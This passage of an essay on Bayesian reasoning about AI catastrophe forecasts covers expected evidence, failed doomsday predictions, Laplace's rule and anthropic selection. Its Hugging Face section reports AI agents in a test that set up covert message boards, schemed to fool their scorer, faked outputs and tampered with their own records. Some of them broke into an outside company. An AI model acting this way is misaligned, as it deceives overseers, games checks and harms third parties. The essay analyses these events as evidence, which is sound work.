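A year with no police call-outs would also have been evidence. On the same invented numbers, such a year has a probability of 0.05 if the forecast is true and 0.10 if it is false, so it would cut the estimate from 10% to 5.3%. Call-outs raise the estimate by 0.50 percentage points with probability 0.905, and their absence lowers it by 4.74 points with probability 0.095. Weighted by probability, the rise and the fall are both 0.45 points, so the expected change is zero.

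This is always so, and Yudkowsky gave the rule a name in a 2007 essay: conservation of expected evidence. Write H for the claim, E for the observation and P(H | E) for the probability of H after someone observes E. Then

P(H) = P(E) × P(H | E) + P(not E) × P(H | not E).

Today's estimate has to equal the average of tomorrow's possible estimates, weighted by how likely each one is. Suppose now that the absence of police would not have counted against the claim, so that P(H | not E) is the same as P(H). The equation becomes

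P(H) = P(E) × P(H | E) + (1 − P(E)) × P(H),

which simplifies to P(H | E) = P(H), as long as E had some chance of happening. If the absence of police would have left the estimate where it was, their presence must leave it there as well.

Anyone can apply this test without the algebra. Someone who took the lockdown of 21 November 2025 as a sign that AI will end the world should say how far their estimate fell on 14 November, an ordinary Friday. The fall may be tiny, because quiet Fridays are common and each is very weak evidence. If the estimate did not fall at all, the lockdown was not evidence either. The test also applies to critics who think the lockdown discredits the forecast. They should have found the forecast a little more credible during all the months in which its believers behaved well.

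### When somebody predicted the police

Some people predict police activity in advance. For example, a blogger might write in January that there is an 80% chance police will go to an AI company's office before the end of the year, and that AI will end the world by 2030. Anyone can score the police forecast at the end of the year. If police do go, its Brier score is 0.04, which is good, but someone who said 98% after only counting past incidents would have scored better, at 0.0004.

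The blogger would also need to have said what kind of police activity counts. Police protecting employees from a threat, as in November 2025, are doing something quite different from police seizing a company's computers. A follower who remembers only that "the police part came true" may be thinking of a kind of visit the blogger didn't predict.

A good score on the forecast about police does not carry over to the one about the end of the world. A call-out that was 98% likely anyway would be little evidence for the blogger's theory over any other. A precise and surprising hit, such as naming the day of a raid months ahead, would be more impressive, but it would mainly suggest that the blogger had a source in the police, which would not give them special knowledge of superintelligence. Some predictions will also be right by chance if enough people make them. If 1,000 people each pick a day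 of the year at random, and incidents occur at OpenAI's offices about 3.8 times a year, around ten of them will be right.

A step that a forecaster derived from the same theory as the catastrophe, such as a particular advance in AI by a particular year, is harder to assess as evidence. The police call-out is a simpler case because no argument about superintelligence implies that officers will visit an office in San Francisco.

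### The outages of November 2026

Between 11 and 17 November 2026, outages hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US National Security Agency, and a network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration caused the longest nationwide grounding of flights in 25 years. The week included Friday the 13th, which a 1960 paper on population growth had named as doomsday. The Associated Press reported in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes...* (2026) that the government and the companies had no evidence that the failures were linked or that a cyberattack had caused them. Microsoft said that AI did not cause its outage.

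Random events cluster more than most people expect, so five large failures in a week can look like a pattern even when they have no common cause. Suppose that outages big enough for the national news happen independently of one another, at an average of one a week (another invented figure). The chance of five or more in any given week is then about 0.4%, and the chance of at least one such week in a year is about 17%, or about one year in six.

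Unlike the police cars, the outages passed the test until they were explained. An AI attacking several large institutions at once would have been very alarming, so a person who saw the first headlines could reasonably become slightly more worried. Once the companies reported separate faults, that person had to become less worried again, because keeping the added worry would violate the equation above.

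AI did play an indirect part. Organisations are hurrying to repair security flaws that AI has found in their software, and hasty repairs can cause failures. The US director of national intelligence attributed the National Security Agency's outage to such repairs. The outage is evidence that AI is good at finding flaws and that repairing them is disruptive. Both would be true even if AI never harmed anyone on purpose, so the likelihood ratio for a forecast of extinction is barely above 1.

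### The break-in at Hugging Face

One report to the police in 2026 did concern the conduct of AI systems. On 16 July, Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that the company had gone to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible. Five days later OpenAI announced that the agents were its own, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). Coxon cited this incident.

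The incident started with a test called ExploitGym, in which an AI agent has to break into software through a particular weakness and hand in a hidden code, the "flag", as proof. Each agent worked in a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment, and was supposed to have no contact with the others. OpenAI later let investigators from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, read about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work, most of it from 7 to 13 July.

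Greenblatt (2026) summarises the findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. On 8 July, an agent set up a covert message board after concluding that it could not solve its task legitimately. More than 50 agents posted on it within hours, and about 1,200 eventually used it. They soon found a way to work out the flag for any task, but wrongly believed that an automatic scorer would fail them for cheating, so they began long joint projects to fool it. About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, which grew out of these projects. In their written reasoning, the reason they gave most often was that they wanted to learn how the scorer worked. More than 7% of the transcripts contained outputs that the agents had deliberately faked, though the agents rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people.

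Catastrophe forecasters describe AI systems that pursue aims nobody gave them, get around controls and harm outsiders on the way. The July incident fell far short of a catastrophe, but it had all of these features on a small scale. It also satisfies the rule about quiet days. If companies had tested thousands of capable agents for years without such an incident, sceptics would rightly have cited that as evidence for their view, so the incident has to count as some evidence against it.

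Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, thinks the Hugging Face attack counts for a great deal as evidence. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026), she lists what she had got wrong. She had expected a few separate escapes, but found teams of agents that had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. She had assumed the agents were trying to get the answers to their tests, but they already had them. She also had not expected agents to end their own runs early to benefit the group, or to put so much effort into tampering with the record of their actions.

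Cotra's most quoted line is that the incident "feels like it's more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She was describing how far AI had moved toward a takeover, not the probability of one. Her starting point was the cheating that researchers had documented six months earlier, when single agents edited a test or looked up an answer file. Someone can think the world is halfway to a takeover and still expect it never to happen. Some readers also thought she was predicting a takeover within six months. On 30 August she explained that she expects leading AI agents will probably be able to set up a "rogue deployment" within that time, meaning a hidden group of agents that keeps running inside an AI company. She thinks it plausible that this could then grow into a takeover.

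People can check this forecast fairly soon, since the six months end in late February 2027. Testers could determine whether agents have the ability, even if none ever tries to use it outside a test. If the ability is clearly missing by then, that will count significantly against her account of how fast the danger is growing.

### What people already knew

A shocking event can carry little information if people who feared the worst and people who did not both expected it. The day after OpenAI's announcement, Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026) argued that this was true of the technical side of the incident. The agents had used at least three previously unknown security flaws, but several independent tests had already shown that the best models could find and combine such flaws. For example, the UK's AI Security Institute had watched two models take over a realistic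 simulation of a company's network, a task it thought would take human experts several working days.

So the agents' skill should have changed almost nobody's mind among those who had followed those results. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, distinguishes this skill from a model's choice to commit what would be a serious crime for a human, merely to do well on a test. There was less warning of that choice, but there was some. The Institute had accidentally given one model an impossible challenge, and the model had tried to get into the testing system itself. Anyone who knew of that case had less reason to be surprised in July, though it involved one model, not hundreds working together.

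A commenter on the LessWrong forum, under *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, wrote that what happened "was already predicted long ago", but added that they had not predicted the details themselves. People who expected in general that AI systems would cheat and deceive deserve some credit when the systems do. How much credit depends on what the doubters expected, and few people on either side had written down a probability.

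### The case for a small update

Richard Hanania, a political writer, accepts that there are reasons for concern but thinks the reaction has gone too far. In *What if We're Already "Solving" Alignment?*, Hanania (2026) imagines engineers who remove a car's seatbelts, airbags and automatic brakes, crash it, and conclude that cars are inherently unsafe. OpenAI's technical report on the incident supports the comparison. The models ran without the safeguards the company puts on its products, and the one that did most of the damage was a research prototype never meant for release.

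The crash-test comparison is incomplete, however, because the car stays on the test track, while these agents left their test environment and broke into a company that had no part in the experiment. The missing safeguards help explain why nobody stopped the agents, but the investigators were asking why hundreds of them had tried. Hanania also argues that new technologies usually show their dangers early, as cars and aeroplanes did by killing people almost at once. This is some comfort about accidents with present systems, but less about superintelligence, which nobody has built yet.

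Higgins (2026), in *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives*, denies that the agents went rogue. Higgins argues that OpenAI failed to restrict them properly, that they followed a logical path to an outside server, and that commentators then repeated what amounted to the company's advertising. Higgins also writes that the agents coordinated "as they were instructed to do". But the investigators found that OpenAI had isolated the agents from one another, and according to Cotra nobody had expected or allowed them to communicate.

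The suspicion about advertising is reasonable. If a company would describe its agents as astonishingly powerful whatever had happened, the description has a likelihood ratio of about 1. But Cotra relies on findings from transcripts that outsiders read, and the episode has been so damaging for OpenAI that it is unlikely to be an advertisement. California's attorney general sued, alleging that the company had tested a dangerous product without proper supervision and then hidden information from the public. Altman disputes this, but he called the incident "a complete mistake" in remarks that Infobae's *Ojalá lo de Hugging Face no hubiese pasado* (2026) reported in Spanish.

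Higgins makes a stronger point about the limits of the investigation. Under the agreement with OpenAI, the investigators could not assess whether the safeguards had worked or how far the break-in went. They looked at only one week of activity, although OpenAI itself says agents had been using unauthorised message boards since May. If careless engineering turned out to explain most of the incident, it would look less like the start of something larger.

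The investigation could also have missed something worse. The investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had played a small part in the attack, to read the transcripts. Platformer quotes them as saying they "cannot rule out" that it lied or gave a misleading picture in some of its analysis. Because the investigation is incomplete, both alarmed and relaxed readers have reason to be less certain of their estimates.

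### Why the ratio is the real dispute

Someone who gave a catastrophe forecast a 10% chance before July had odds of 1 to 9. If they think the break-in was twice as likely if the forecast is true as if it is false, the odds become 2 to 9, which is 2 out of 11, or about 18%. This is a large change for one piece of news, about sixteen times the half-point change from the police call-out.

The arithmetic is trivial. The hard part is the 2, as the following invented numbers show.

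| View of the break-in | Probability if forecast is true | Probability if forecast is false | Likelihood ratio | 10% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careless testing would cause it either way | 0.50 | 0.45 | 1.1 | 11% |
| Dangerous AI makes it twice as likely | 0.40 | 0.20 | 2 | 18% |
| AI that poses no great danger would rarely do this | 0.40 | 0.08 | 5 | 36% |
| Truly dangerous AI would have hidden better | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.75 | 8% |

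Higgins and Hanania are closer to the top row, and Cotra is closer to the third. There is a serious argument for the last row, though it may look perverse. If AI systems misbehave early and clumsily, people get a chance to notice and respond. After the break-in, Altman moved a quarter of the engineers who had been building products to safety work, according to Infobae. Cotra calls the incident a major warning shot, but worries that future agents will cover their tracks better and that another clear warning may not come before it is too late.

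All four people could agree on every fact in the investigators' report and still give estimates anywhere from 8% to 36%. For the late train, anyone could look up how often the platform was packed on days when the train was on time. There is no such record of worlds in which AI turned out to be safe, so the third column of the table is guesswork. Most of the argument about Hugging Face is about that column, even when the participants talk as if they disagree about what the agents did.

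Experiments could improve the guess. Several comments on the LessWrong post blame the test itself, because the investigators estimated that about 30 to 40% of its target programs could not be broken in the intended way. Impossible tasks are known to make AI systems cheat. If the same agents behaved well whenever their tasks were solvable, the break-in would be better evidence about the test than about AI in general. The ratio would then fall, but it would stay above 1 because AI systems at work will also meet tasks they can't do. If the agents also misbehaved on ordinary tasks, the ratio would rise.

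The investigators could not run that experiment on the main model. OpenAI says it deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident and restricted research access to it. That may have been prudent, but it makes the most direct evidence on the disputed number unavailable for now.

The ratio also depends on which claim someone is testing. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety company Apollo Research, called the hack "clear evidence that the world currently doesn't know how to build these systems safely" (quoted in CBS News' *The OpenAI-Hugging Face hack was just the beginning, experts say*). The ratio is high for that claim, because July's events would have been very unlikely if the world did know how. It is much lower for the claim that AI will kill everyone within ten years, since many things would still have to go wrong after a company temporarily loses control of some agents.

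### One event, many reports

The public learned of the break-in in four stages. Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI took responsibility on 21 July. In early August, OpenAI's researchers revealed that the agents had first exploited a weakness in the company's own infrastructure, as Axios reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026). The investigators' report came out in late August. A reader who started at 10% and doubled the odds that the prediction was right at each announcement would have reached 64%, while one who heard the whole story at once and doubled them once would be at 18%.

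Later reports can still add evidence, depending on how much more probable their new details are if the forecast is true than if it is false, given what the reader already knew. OpenAI's admission of responsibility established whose agents these were, which matters for the lawsuit but has little to do with extinction. The scale of the cooperation was new even to an investigator. California's lawsuit in November rested mostly on events that readers had known about since the summer.

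Similar incidents reported after the first one add less evidence, because they were not independent of it. In the days after the news broke, Anthropic and Meta both disclosed that their models had reached outside networks during tests, and CBS News reports that researchers later found a board with about 18,000 messages between OpenAI agents on an obscure German wiki. The companies train and test their models in broadly similar ways, and people had begun to look for such cases because of the first one. If the first incident has a likelihood ratio of 2, the next might have a ratio of 1.2 and the one after that 1.1. Together they would raise a probability of 10% to about 23%, whereas three ratios of 2 would raise it to 47%.

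Sceptics can double count too. Ten columnists who each point out that nobody died at Hugging Face have made one observation between them.

The most common way to double-count evidence may be to count an incident and then count experts' alarm about it. Coxon cited the break-in among his reasons for worry, and Hubinger's post about a risk above 10% appeared in the same weeks, when the field was discussing the break-in. Someone who raises their estimate because of the break-in, and raises it again because the break-in frightened Coxon, has counted the same event twice. Coxon's fear is additional evidence only to the extent that it rests on things he saw at OpenAI and Anthropic that the public has not seen.

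## Doomsday predictions whose date has passed

Nobody can yet tell whether Hubinger's or Coxon's forecast is right, but some earlier predictions of the end of the world named dates that have passed. The most recent was Friday 13 November 2026. Heinz von Foerster, a physicist at the University of Illinois, and his students Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot named that day "doomsday" in *Science* in November 1960. They calculated that the human population would approach infinity that day if it kept growing as it had for two thousand years. They wrote that people would be "squeezed to death" rather than starve.

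Fruit flies in a jar multiply more slowly as the jar fills up. Von Foerster and his students argued that humans are different because they can communicate and cooperate, so a larger population solves more problems and grows faster. They expressed this as

N = K / (t₀ − t)^k

where N is the world population, t is the date and t₀ is doomsday. They gathered 24 estimates of the world population since the time of Christ and looked for the values of K, k and t₀ that fitted best, using least squares (choosing the curve with the smallest total of squared gaps between it and the data). The best fit had K = 179 billion, k = 0.99 and t₀ = 2026.87, with a typical error of about 7%.

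Under ordinary exponential growth, a population doubles at fixed intervals and never reaches infinity. In this formula, k is almost 1, so the population doubles whenever the time left until doomsday halves. In 1960 there were 67 years left, so the next three doublings would take about 33, 17 and 8 years. For 12 November 2026, the formula gives about 60 trillion people, with roughly two square metres of land each.

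The exact day was partly a joke. IBTimes UK's *End of the World Prediction* notes that 0.87 of the way through a year is mid-November, but that 13 November was also von Foerster's birthday. It also gives the margin of error as plus or minus 5.5 years, so the formula's range ran from May 2021 to May 2032. The population scientist Joel Cohen told Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, that the choice of day "was a joke". MacEachern, in *Dr. Doom and the Housewife*, notes that von Foerster had trained as a magician, and found in his private papers that the team first planned to have humanity "choke" to death. But von Foerster also seriously defended the mathematics against critics.

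The formula did well for three decades, as the following figures show. The formula's populations come from Pielke (2026), in *Doomsday Friday*.

| Year | Population by the formula | Actual population | Yearly growth the formula requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 billion | 3.0 billion | 1.5% |
| 1990 | 5.0 billion | 5.3 billion | 2.7% |
| 2020 | 26.6 billion | 7.9 billion | 14% |
| Start of 2026 | over 200 billion | 8.3 billion | 114% |

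According to SciTechDaily's *Scientists Predicted Humanity Would End on November 13, 2026* (2026), von Foerster's population formula outperformed most demographers through the 1970s and 1980s and began to fail only around 1993. But the doomsday prediction needed growth to keep speeding up, and growth peaked at about 2.3% a year in 1963 and then slowed. Cohen told Popular Science, in *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (2026), that von Foerster "got the picture right just as that picture ceased to be right". Someone checking only the total population in 1990 would have thought the theory was holding up well, although growth had been slowing for decades. Many curves that give similar populations for 1990 give very different ones for 2026, so thirty years of accurate figures were weak evidence for doomsday.

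### The day Outlook was down

Briefly News' *Friday 13th Doomsday Prediction* (2026) collected comments from people who had seen a video about a doomsday prediction for that date. Microsoft's email service, Outlook, was down when the date arrived, and one person wrote, "Well Microsoft is down... I guess that counts." The commenter was probably joking, but people seriously count unrelated events in this way when they remember a prediction's date and forget what was supposed to happen on it.

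Von Foerster's prediction was about the number of people alive. An email outage doesn't change that number, so it could not have fulfilled the prediction. The timing was not exact either, because the outage began on Thursday the 12th, according to NPR's *A negative Outlook* (2026). If any large misfortune on the right day counted, almost every doomsday prediction would come true, since there is bad news somewhere every day.

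Pielke notes that the 1960 calculation showed the population approaching infinity if it kept growing as it had. The population did not keep growing that way, because families chose to have fewer children. Strictly speaking, then, events refuted only the title. The paper called for the birth rate to fall by about half, and the global rate is now slightly less than half its 1960 level.

### The argument from failed doomsdays

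Other people predicted catastrophe with fewer conditions. In *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism* (September 2026), the political scientist John Mueller uses several such warnings to argue against the fear that AI will wipe out humanity. After the First World War, a British prime minister and many others said that the next war would destroy European civilisation. After the Second, H. G. Wells wrote that the end of everything we call life was "close at hand", the diplomat Joseph Grew called war with the Soviet Union "as certain as anything in this world", and the historian Arnold Toynbee thought the recent war had not been the climax of a series of escalating wars. In 1979 the international relations scholar Hans Morgenthau wrote that a third world war was coming and that nothing could prevent it. Mueller also cites Jonathan Schell's 1982 bestseller, *The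 Fate of the Earth*, which said that people would soon have to choose between extinction and nuclear disarmament.

In *The Population Bomb* (1968), the biologist Paul Ehrlich wrote that in the 1970s and 1980s "hundreds of millions of people will starve to death" (quoted in Nautilus, *In 1960, Mathematicians Predicted that Earth's Population Would Reach Infinity*, 2026). Famines in those decades killed millions, not hundreds of millions. Hektoen International, a journal of medical humanities, attributes the difference to farming, which improved faster than the population grew.

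These people had studied their subjects for years, and other experts took them seriously. If people like that made convincing cases for one catastrophe after another and the world survived them all, then it must be easy to make a convincing case for doom when none is coming. Respected people's alarm about AI is then weak evidence that it will end the world, because respected people would probably be alarmed about something in any decade.

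They also tended to extend a trend and underestimate how people would respond. Families had fewer children, farmers raised their yields, and the Cold War ended without the predicted war. Someone who projects AI progress to 2030 and assumes that engineers and governments will do nothing new about the danger may be making the same mistake. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* argues that the public's demand for technological doomsdays has exceeded the supply since the First World War. Mueller sees the same habit in how alarm moved from the Soviet Union to Japan, China, terrorism and now AI.

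This is a good argument for distrusting confident predictions of doom, including the 95% forecast, but it is less damaging to a 10% forecast. Mueller complains that if people are still here in a decade, today's alarmists will say they were "90 percent right". People who gave a 10% forecast would be wrong to boast, because survival slightly favours lower forecasts, but they also thought ten safe years were the most likely outcome.

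Mueller's explanation of why the predictions failed also gives some support to people who warn of disaster. He agrees with a *New York Times* editorial that society can restrain a dangerous technology once it decides to. If nuclear war didn't happen partly because frightened people worked to prevent it, the record of failed predictions is a reason to take warnings seriously and act on them. Morgenthau, who thought nothing could be done, would still have been wrong.

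### Laplace's rule

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out a simple way to turn a record of failures into a probability. Suppose every prediction in a group has the same unknown chance p of coming true, and that every value of p from 0 to 1 seems equally plausible at the start. After n failures, the weight on each value of p is proportional to (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance that the next prediction comes true is the weighted average of p, which is

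∫ p(1 − p)ⁿ dp ÷ ∫ (1 − p)ⁿ dp

= 1/((n + 1)(n + 2)) ÷ 1/(n + 1)

= 1/(n + 2),

where both integrals run from 0 to 1. After eight failures and no successes, for example, the chance for the ninth is 1 in 10. The answer depends heavily on which predictions count as the same kind.

| Group of failed predictions | Failures | Chance that the next comes true |
|---|---|---|
| Expired predictions of extinction by AI, if there are none | 0 | 50% |
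| The six warnings Mueller cites | 6 | 12.5% |
| Those six, Ehrlich's famines and the 1960 doomsday | 8 | 10% |
| 100 doomsday predictions, religious and secular (an invented count) | 100 | 1% |
| 1,000 such predictions (an invented count) | 1,000 | 0.1% |

The rule gives 12.5% for Mueller's own list, above the minimum of 10% in Hubinger's post. To bring the figure down to 1%, a critic needs 98 failures, and can reach that number only by including predictions that have little in common with warnings about AI, such as those of preachers who calculated a date from the Bible. The 50% in the top row is not a good estimate either, because it restates Laplace's assumption that, before any evidence, a prediction is as likely to come true as not, which nobody should assume about the end of the world.

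One reasonable way to group doomsday predictions is by the expertise of the people who make them. In 2008 a man in Hawaii sued to stop the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, because he feared it would create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. Physicists examined this possibility and rejected it. But some of the people warning about AI build AI systems. That puts their warnings in a smaller and more worrying group, although Morgenthau and Ehrlich were also experts.

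A list of failed predictions also leaves out the successes. Epidemiologists who warned for years of a pandemic were right in 2020. Laplace's rule puts the chance that the next prediction comes true at (s + 1)/(n + 2), where s is the number of successes in n predictions. Adding the pandemic to the eight failures raises that chance from 10% to 2 in 11, or 18%. A pandemic that people survive is a different kind of event from extinction, but so are the famines in the failed predictions.

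### False alarms on the way to a real danger

Even a long series of false alarms may not show that a danger is unreal. Scott Alexander argues this in an essay (Astral Codex Ten Podcast, 2024). He imagines a patient who wants to try an experimental drug. The doctor warns against taking 100 milligrams because nobody knows whether it is safe, but the patient takes it and is fine. The same thing happens at 250 and 500 milligrams. The patient concludes that the doctor is a fraud, takes 1,000 milligrams and dies.

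An example with invented numbers shows what the patient got wrong. Suppose the doctor thinks the lethal dose is equally likely to be below 100 milligrams, between 100 and 250, between 250 and 500, or between 500 and 1,000, with a 20% chance of each, and that there is a 20% chance the drug is harmless at all these doses. The first dose, 100 milligrams, has a 20% chance of killing the patient. If the patient survives, four equally likely possibilities remain, so the 250-milligram dose has a 25% chance of being fatal. If the patient keeps surviving, the risk rises to 33% at 500 milligrams and 50% at 1,000.

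Each survival also raises the chance that the drug is harmless at every dose, from 20% at the start to 50% before the last dose. The patient is right to trust the drug more after surviving 500 milligrams, but the next dose is still the most dangerous so far. The doctor's record is also respectable, because risks of 20%, 25% and 33% imply a 40% chance of surviving all three doses. If the doctor had claimed a 90% risk each time, the implied chance would have been only 0.1%, and the patient would have had good reason to distrust the doctor's estimates.

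Alexander applies this to people who worried about AI models that took 10²³ calculations to train, then 10²⁴, then 10²⁵. New models are more like larger doses than repeated ones, so the safety of one model is only limited evidence that a much more capable successor will be safe. But he assumes that a lethal dose exists. The patient and the doctor disagree about that, and the example can't show which of them is right.

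The doctor's reasoning would become an excuse if no dose could change the doctor's mind. Alexander also mentions Fidel Castro, whose death people wrongly expected many times. The false alarms didn't show that Castro was immortal, and he died in 2016 at 90. But if he had lived to 150, his doctors would have had to reconsider. People who warn about AI should likewise say in advance how capable a system would have to be, and how long people would have to live safely alongside it, before they would admit they were wrong.

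### Did people who fear AI set dates that failed?

Documented cases of AI safety advocates naming a date for catastrophe and missing it are hard to find, though critics often say they have done so. The open letter of March 2023 that called for a six-month pause gave no date for a catastrophe. Neither did the one-sentence statement on extinction risk that many leading researchers signed that May, nor Yudkowsky's article in *Time* magazine the same year. In 2023 Hinton expected AI smarter than humans in five to twenty years, so that forecast can't be overdue before 2043. OpenAI delayed the full release of its model GPT-2 in 2019 because it feared misuse such as disinformation, not extinction.

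The closest thing to a failed date is a prediction about nanotechnology rather than AI. In the late 1990s Yudkowsky, then about 20, expected advanced nanotechnology by 2010 and thought it would wipe out humanity by default. This counts against his early judgment, though he made the prediction before he developed his present views on AI.

Critics can also point to strict rules that people proposed for models that turned out to be harmless. In 2023 The Future Society, a nonprofit that works on AI policy, put models that took between 10²³ and 10²⁶ calculations to train in a class that could threaten humanity's existence if seriously misaligned. Meta had already released a model above the lower limit. Proposing precautions isn't the same as predicting disaster, but it only makes sense if disaster is possible. Advocates who set the threshold far too low should expect people to trust their next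 one less.

Critics will be able to check both claims in late 2027, when Shlegeris's year and the period in which Coxon said things could get out of control end.

### Whether survivors can learn from a clean record

A list of past predictions of human extinction can contain only failures, because nobody would be left to add a success. Milan Ćirković worked out the consequence for natural disasters in *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007). Let P be the chance that a catastrophe happened in some past period and Q the chance that humans would have come through it. Among worlds that still have people in them, the share with such a catastrophe in their past is

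PQ / (1 − P + PQ).

Suppose a catastrophe has a 50% chance of happening (P), and people have a 10% chance of surviving it (Q). Out of 1,000 such worlds, 500 have no catastrophe, 450 have one that kills everyone, and 50 have one that some people survive. Only about 9% of the 550 worlds that still have people have had a catastrophe, although the true chance was 50%. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argued in *Anthropic shadow* that this effect makes scientists underestimate the frequency of asteroid impacts, supervolcanic eruptions and nearby stellar explosions. The "shadow" is the part of history that nobody could have lived to observe.

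Thomas, who gave the supervolcano example, denies that this makes the historical record misleading. Adding 1,000 safe worlds, each with a 1% chance of catastrophe, makes the disagreement clearer. Of these, 990 have no catastrophe, nine have a catastrophe that kills everyone, and one has a catastrophe with survivors. Suppose the people in some world find no catastrophe in their historical record and want to know whether their world is dangerous or safe.

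If they take their own existence for granted, they compare 500 clean records among 550 inhabited dangerous worlds (91%) with 990 among 991 inhabited safe worlds (99.9%), so the clean record favours safety by only 1.1 to 1. But their existence is also evidence, because far more of the safe worlds still have people in them. If they count it, they compare 500 out of 1,000 with 990 out of 1,000, and the evidence favours safety by almost 2 to 1. An observer safely outside both kinds of world would reach the same figure. Thomas's view leads to the larger ratio, and it seems better, because the smaller ratio leaves out the fact that these people exist.

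Researchers can also look for evidence that is not skewed by the fact that only survivors can observe it. *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* considers whether cosmic events or particle accelerators might destroy the planet. Tegmark and Bostrom reasoned that if such events were common in nature, most observers would live on planets that formed early, before a catastrophe had time to strike. From the Earth's fairly late formation, they calculated that such natural events happen less than once in a billion years. There is no comparable natural record for estimating the risk from AI.

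Defenders of AI forecasts can't dismiss Mueller's whole list as a selection effect, because most of the disasters on it would have left people alive to confirm the prediction. Ehrlich's famines would have left billions alive, and a third world war would probably have left many survivors.

### How forecasters explain a miss

The psychologist Philip Tetlock collected forecasts from 284 experts on politics and economics for *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), and later asked some of them about the forecasts that had failed. Experts who had been confident and wrong generally changed their minds less than their own earlier statements implied they should. Many explained the failure away. Tetlock lists seven such defences, four of which often come up in arguments about doomsday.

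A forecaster may claim to have been wrong only about the timing. Pielke describes a case where this was partly fair. Seismologists gave a 95% chance that an earthquake would strike Parkfield, California, within a period that ended in early 1993. An earthquake of about the expected size did not come until 2004, so they were right that the fault would slip but too confident about when. By contrast, when the American preacher Harold Camping's Judgment Day failed to arrive on 21 May 2011, he said it had happened spiritually and that the physical end would come on 21 October.

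The timing defence is legitimate when the forecaster gave a range of dates in advance, is still within it, and the process behind the forecast is still under way. Von Foerster's range runs until 2032, but the defence fails for him because the population is almost 200 billion below what his formula predicts and population growth is slowing. The same test applies to *AI 2027*, whose team has changed its dates.

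Another defence is that the event almost happened. Experts who expected Quebec to leave Canada could point to the 1995 referendum, which the separatists lost by about one percentage point. People who predicted nuclear war could point to September 1983, when a Soviet warning system reported American missiles that did not exist and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm. A near miss confirmed by independent records is good evidence that the event deserved a substantial probability, but it doesn't justify Morgenthau's claim that the war was inevitable. A forecaster who uses this defence should also admit when a correct forecast was nearly wrong.

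The third defence is that an outside shock prevented the predicted outcome. If a forecaster says that AI will reach some ability by 2030 provided the supply of advanced chips continues, and a war then stops the supply, the forecast has not failed because its condition was not met. But if the forecaster gave an unconditional probability of 80%, the other 20% should already have covered the chance of war. Ehrlich could not call better harvests a shock, since a forecast of famine is largely a forecast about harvests, and new high-yield varieties of wheat were already spreading when he wrote. He had also said that the deaths would come in spite of any crash programmes.

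Finally, a forecaster may call the error a useful mistake. Some experts who had overestimated the Soviet threat told Tetlock that it was better to err in that direction. Paul and Anne Ehrlich defended *The Population Bomb* in 2009 partly by saying it had alerted millions of people. This defense can justify taking precautions, as Alexander's doctor did, but not the probability the forecaster gave. A forecaster can give a danger 5% and still recommend caution, which leaves no mistake to excuse, so giving 95% to get people's attention is dishonest.

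Anyone who uses this defence also has to count the harm done by the false alarm. Pielke points to the forced sterilisations in India in the 1970s and China's one-child policy, which governments adopted out of fear of overpopulation. Precautions against AI would have different drawbacks, but they would still have some.

When a predicted disaster doesn't happen, people sometimes say that the warning prevented it. Programmers spent years repairing software that could not handle dates after 1999, so the quiet New Year's Day of 2000 did not prove that the danger had been imaginary. We can test the claim by looking at places that did little to prepare. Countries that spent much less on repairs, such as Italy, also had few serious failures, which suggests that some of the effort elsewhere was unnecessary.

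Sceptics use the same defences. Someone who predicted in 2023 that AI progress would stall by 2025, and now says it will stall soon, is claiming that only the timing was wrong.

### When Prophecy Fails

Critics of AI forecasters often cite *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), an account of people who believed more strongly after their doomsday prediction failed. The psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter described a small group near Chicago around Dorothy Martin, whom they called Marian Keech. Martin said that beings from another planet had told her a flood would destroy much of the world on 21 December 1954, and that a flying saucer would rescue the believers. Festinger and his colleagues, along with observers they hired, joined the group by pretending to believe.

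No saucer came, and early in the morning, according to the book, Martin received a message that the group's faith had saved the world. Members who had avoided reporters then began calling newspapers and seeking converts. Festinger argued that people who have given up jobs and possessions for a belief find it painful to admit they were wrong, and can ease the pain by persuading others. He developed this into the theory of cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding beliefs that conflict with each other or with one's actions.

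In 2025 Thomas Kelly challenged this account in the *Journal of the History of the Behavioral Sciences*, using newly opened papers from Festinger's archive. Kelly found that the group had sought converts well before the failed date, and that it broke up soon afterwards and its members stopped recruiting. Martin herself recanted. The papers also show that the researchers interfered with the group they were supposed to be observing. They fabricated psychic messages, and Riecken posed as a spiritual authority. He later admitted that he had helped bring about the climax.

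Kelly's findings remove much of the support for the idea that a failed doomsday prediction typically makes believers more committed, though they do not refute cognitive dissonance theory, which psychologists have tested in many other ways. Given these findings, critics can't assume that people who fear AI will keep believing their forecasts after the predicted date passes. Even if they did, their stubbornness would be evidence about them and not about AI.

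## Forecasting tournaments and long-term risk

Superforecasters are people who have predicted events such as elections, wars and prices unusually well in tournaments, mostly on questions that resolved within two years. Nobody has a record of forecasting extinctions, but if superforecasters' skill carries over to extinction, their estimates deserve more trust than Hubinger's or Mueller's. The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies how well people predict, looked for evidence on whether it does in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament.

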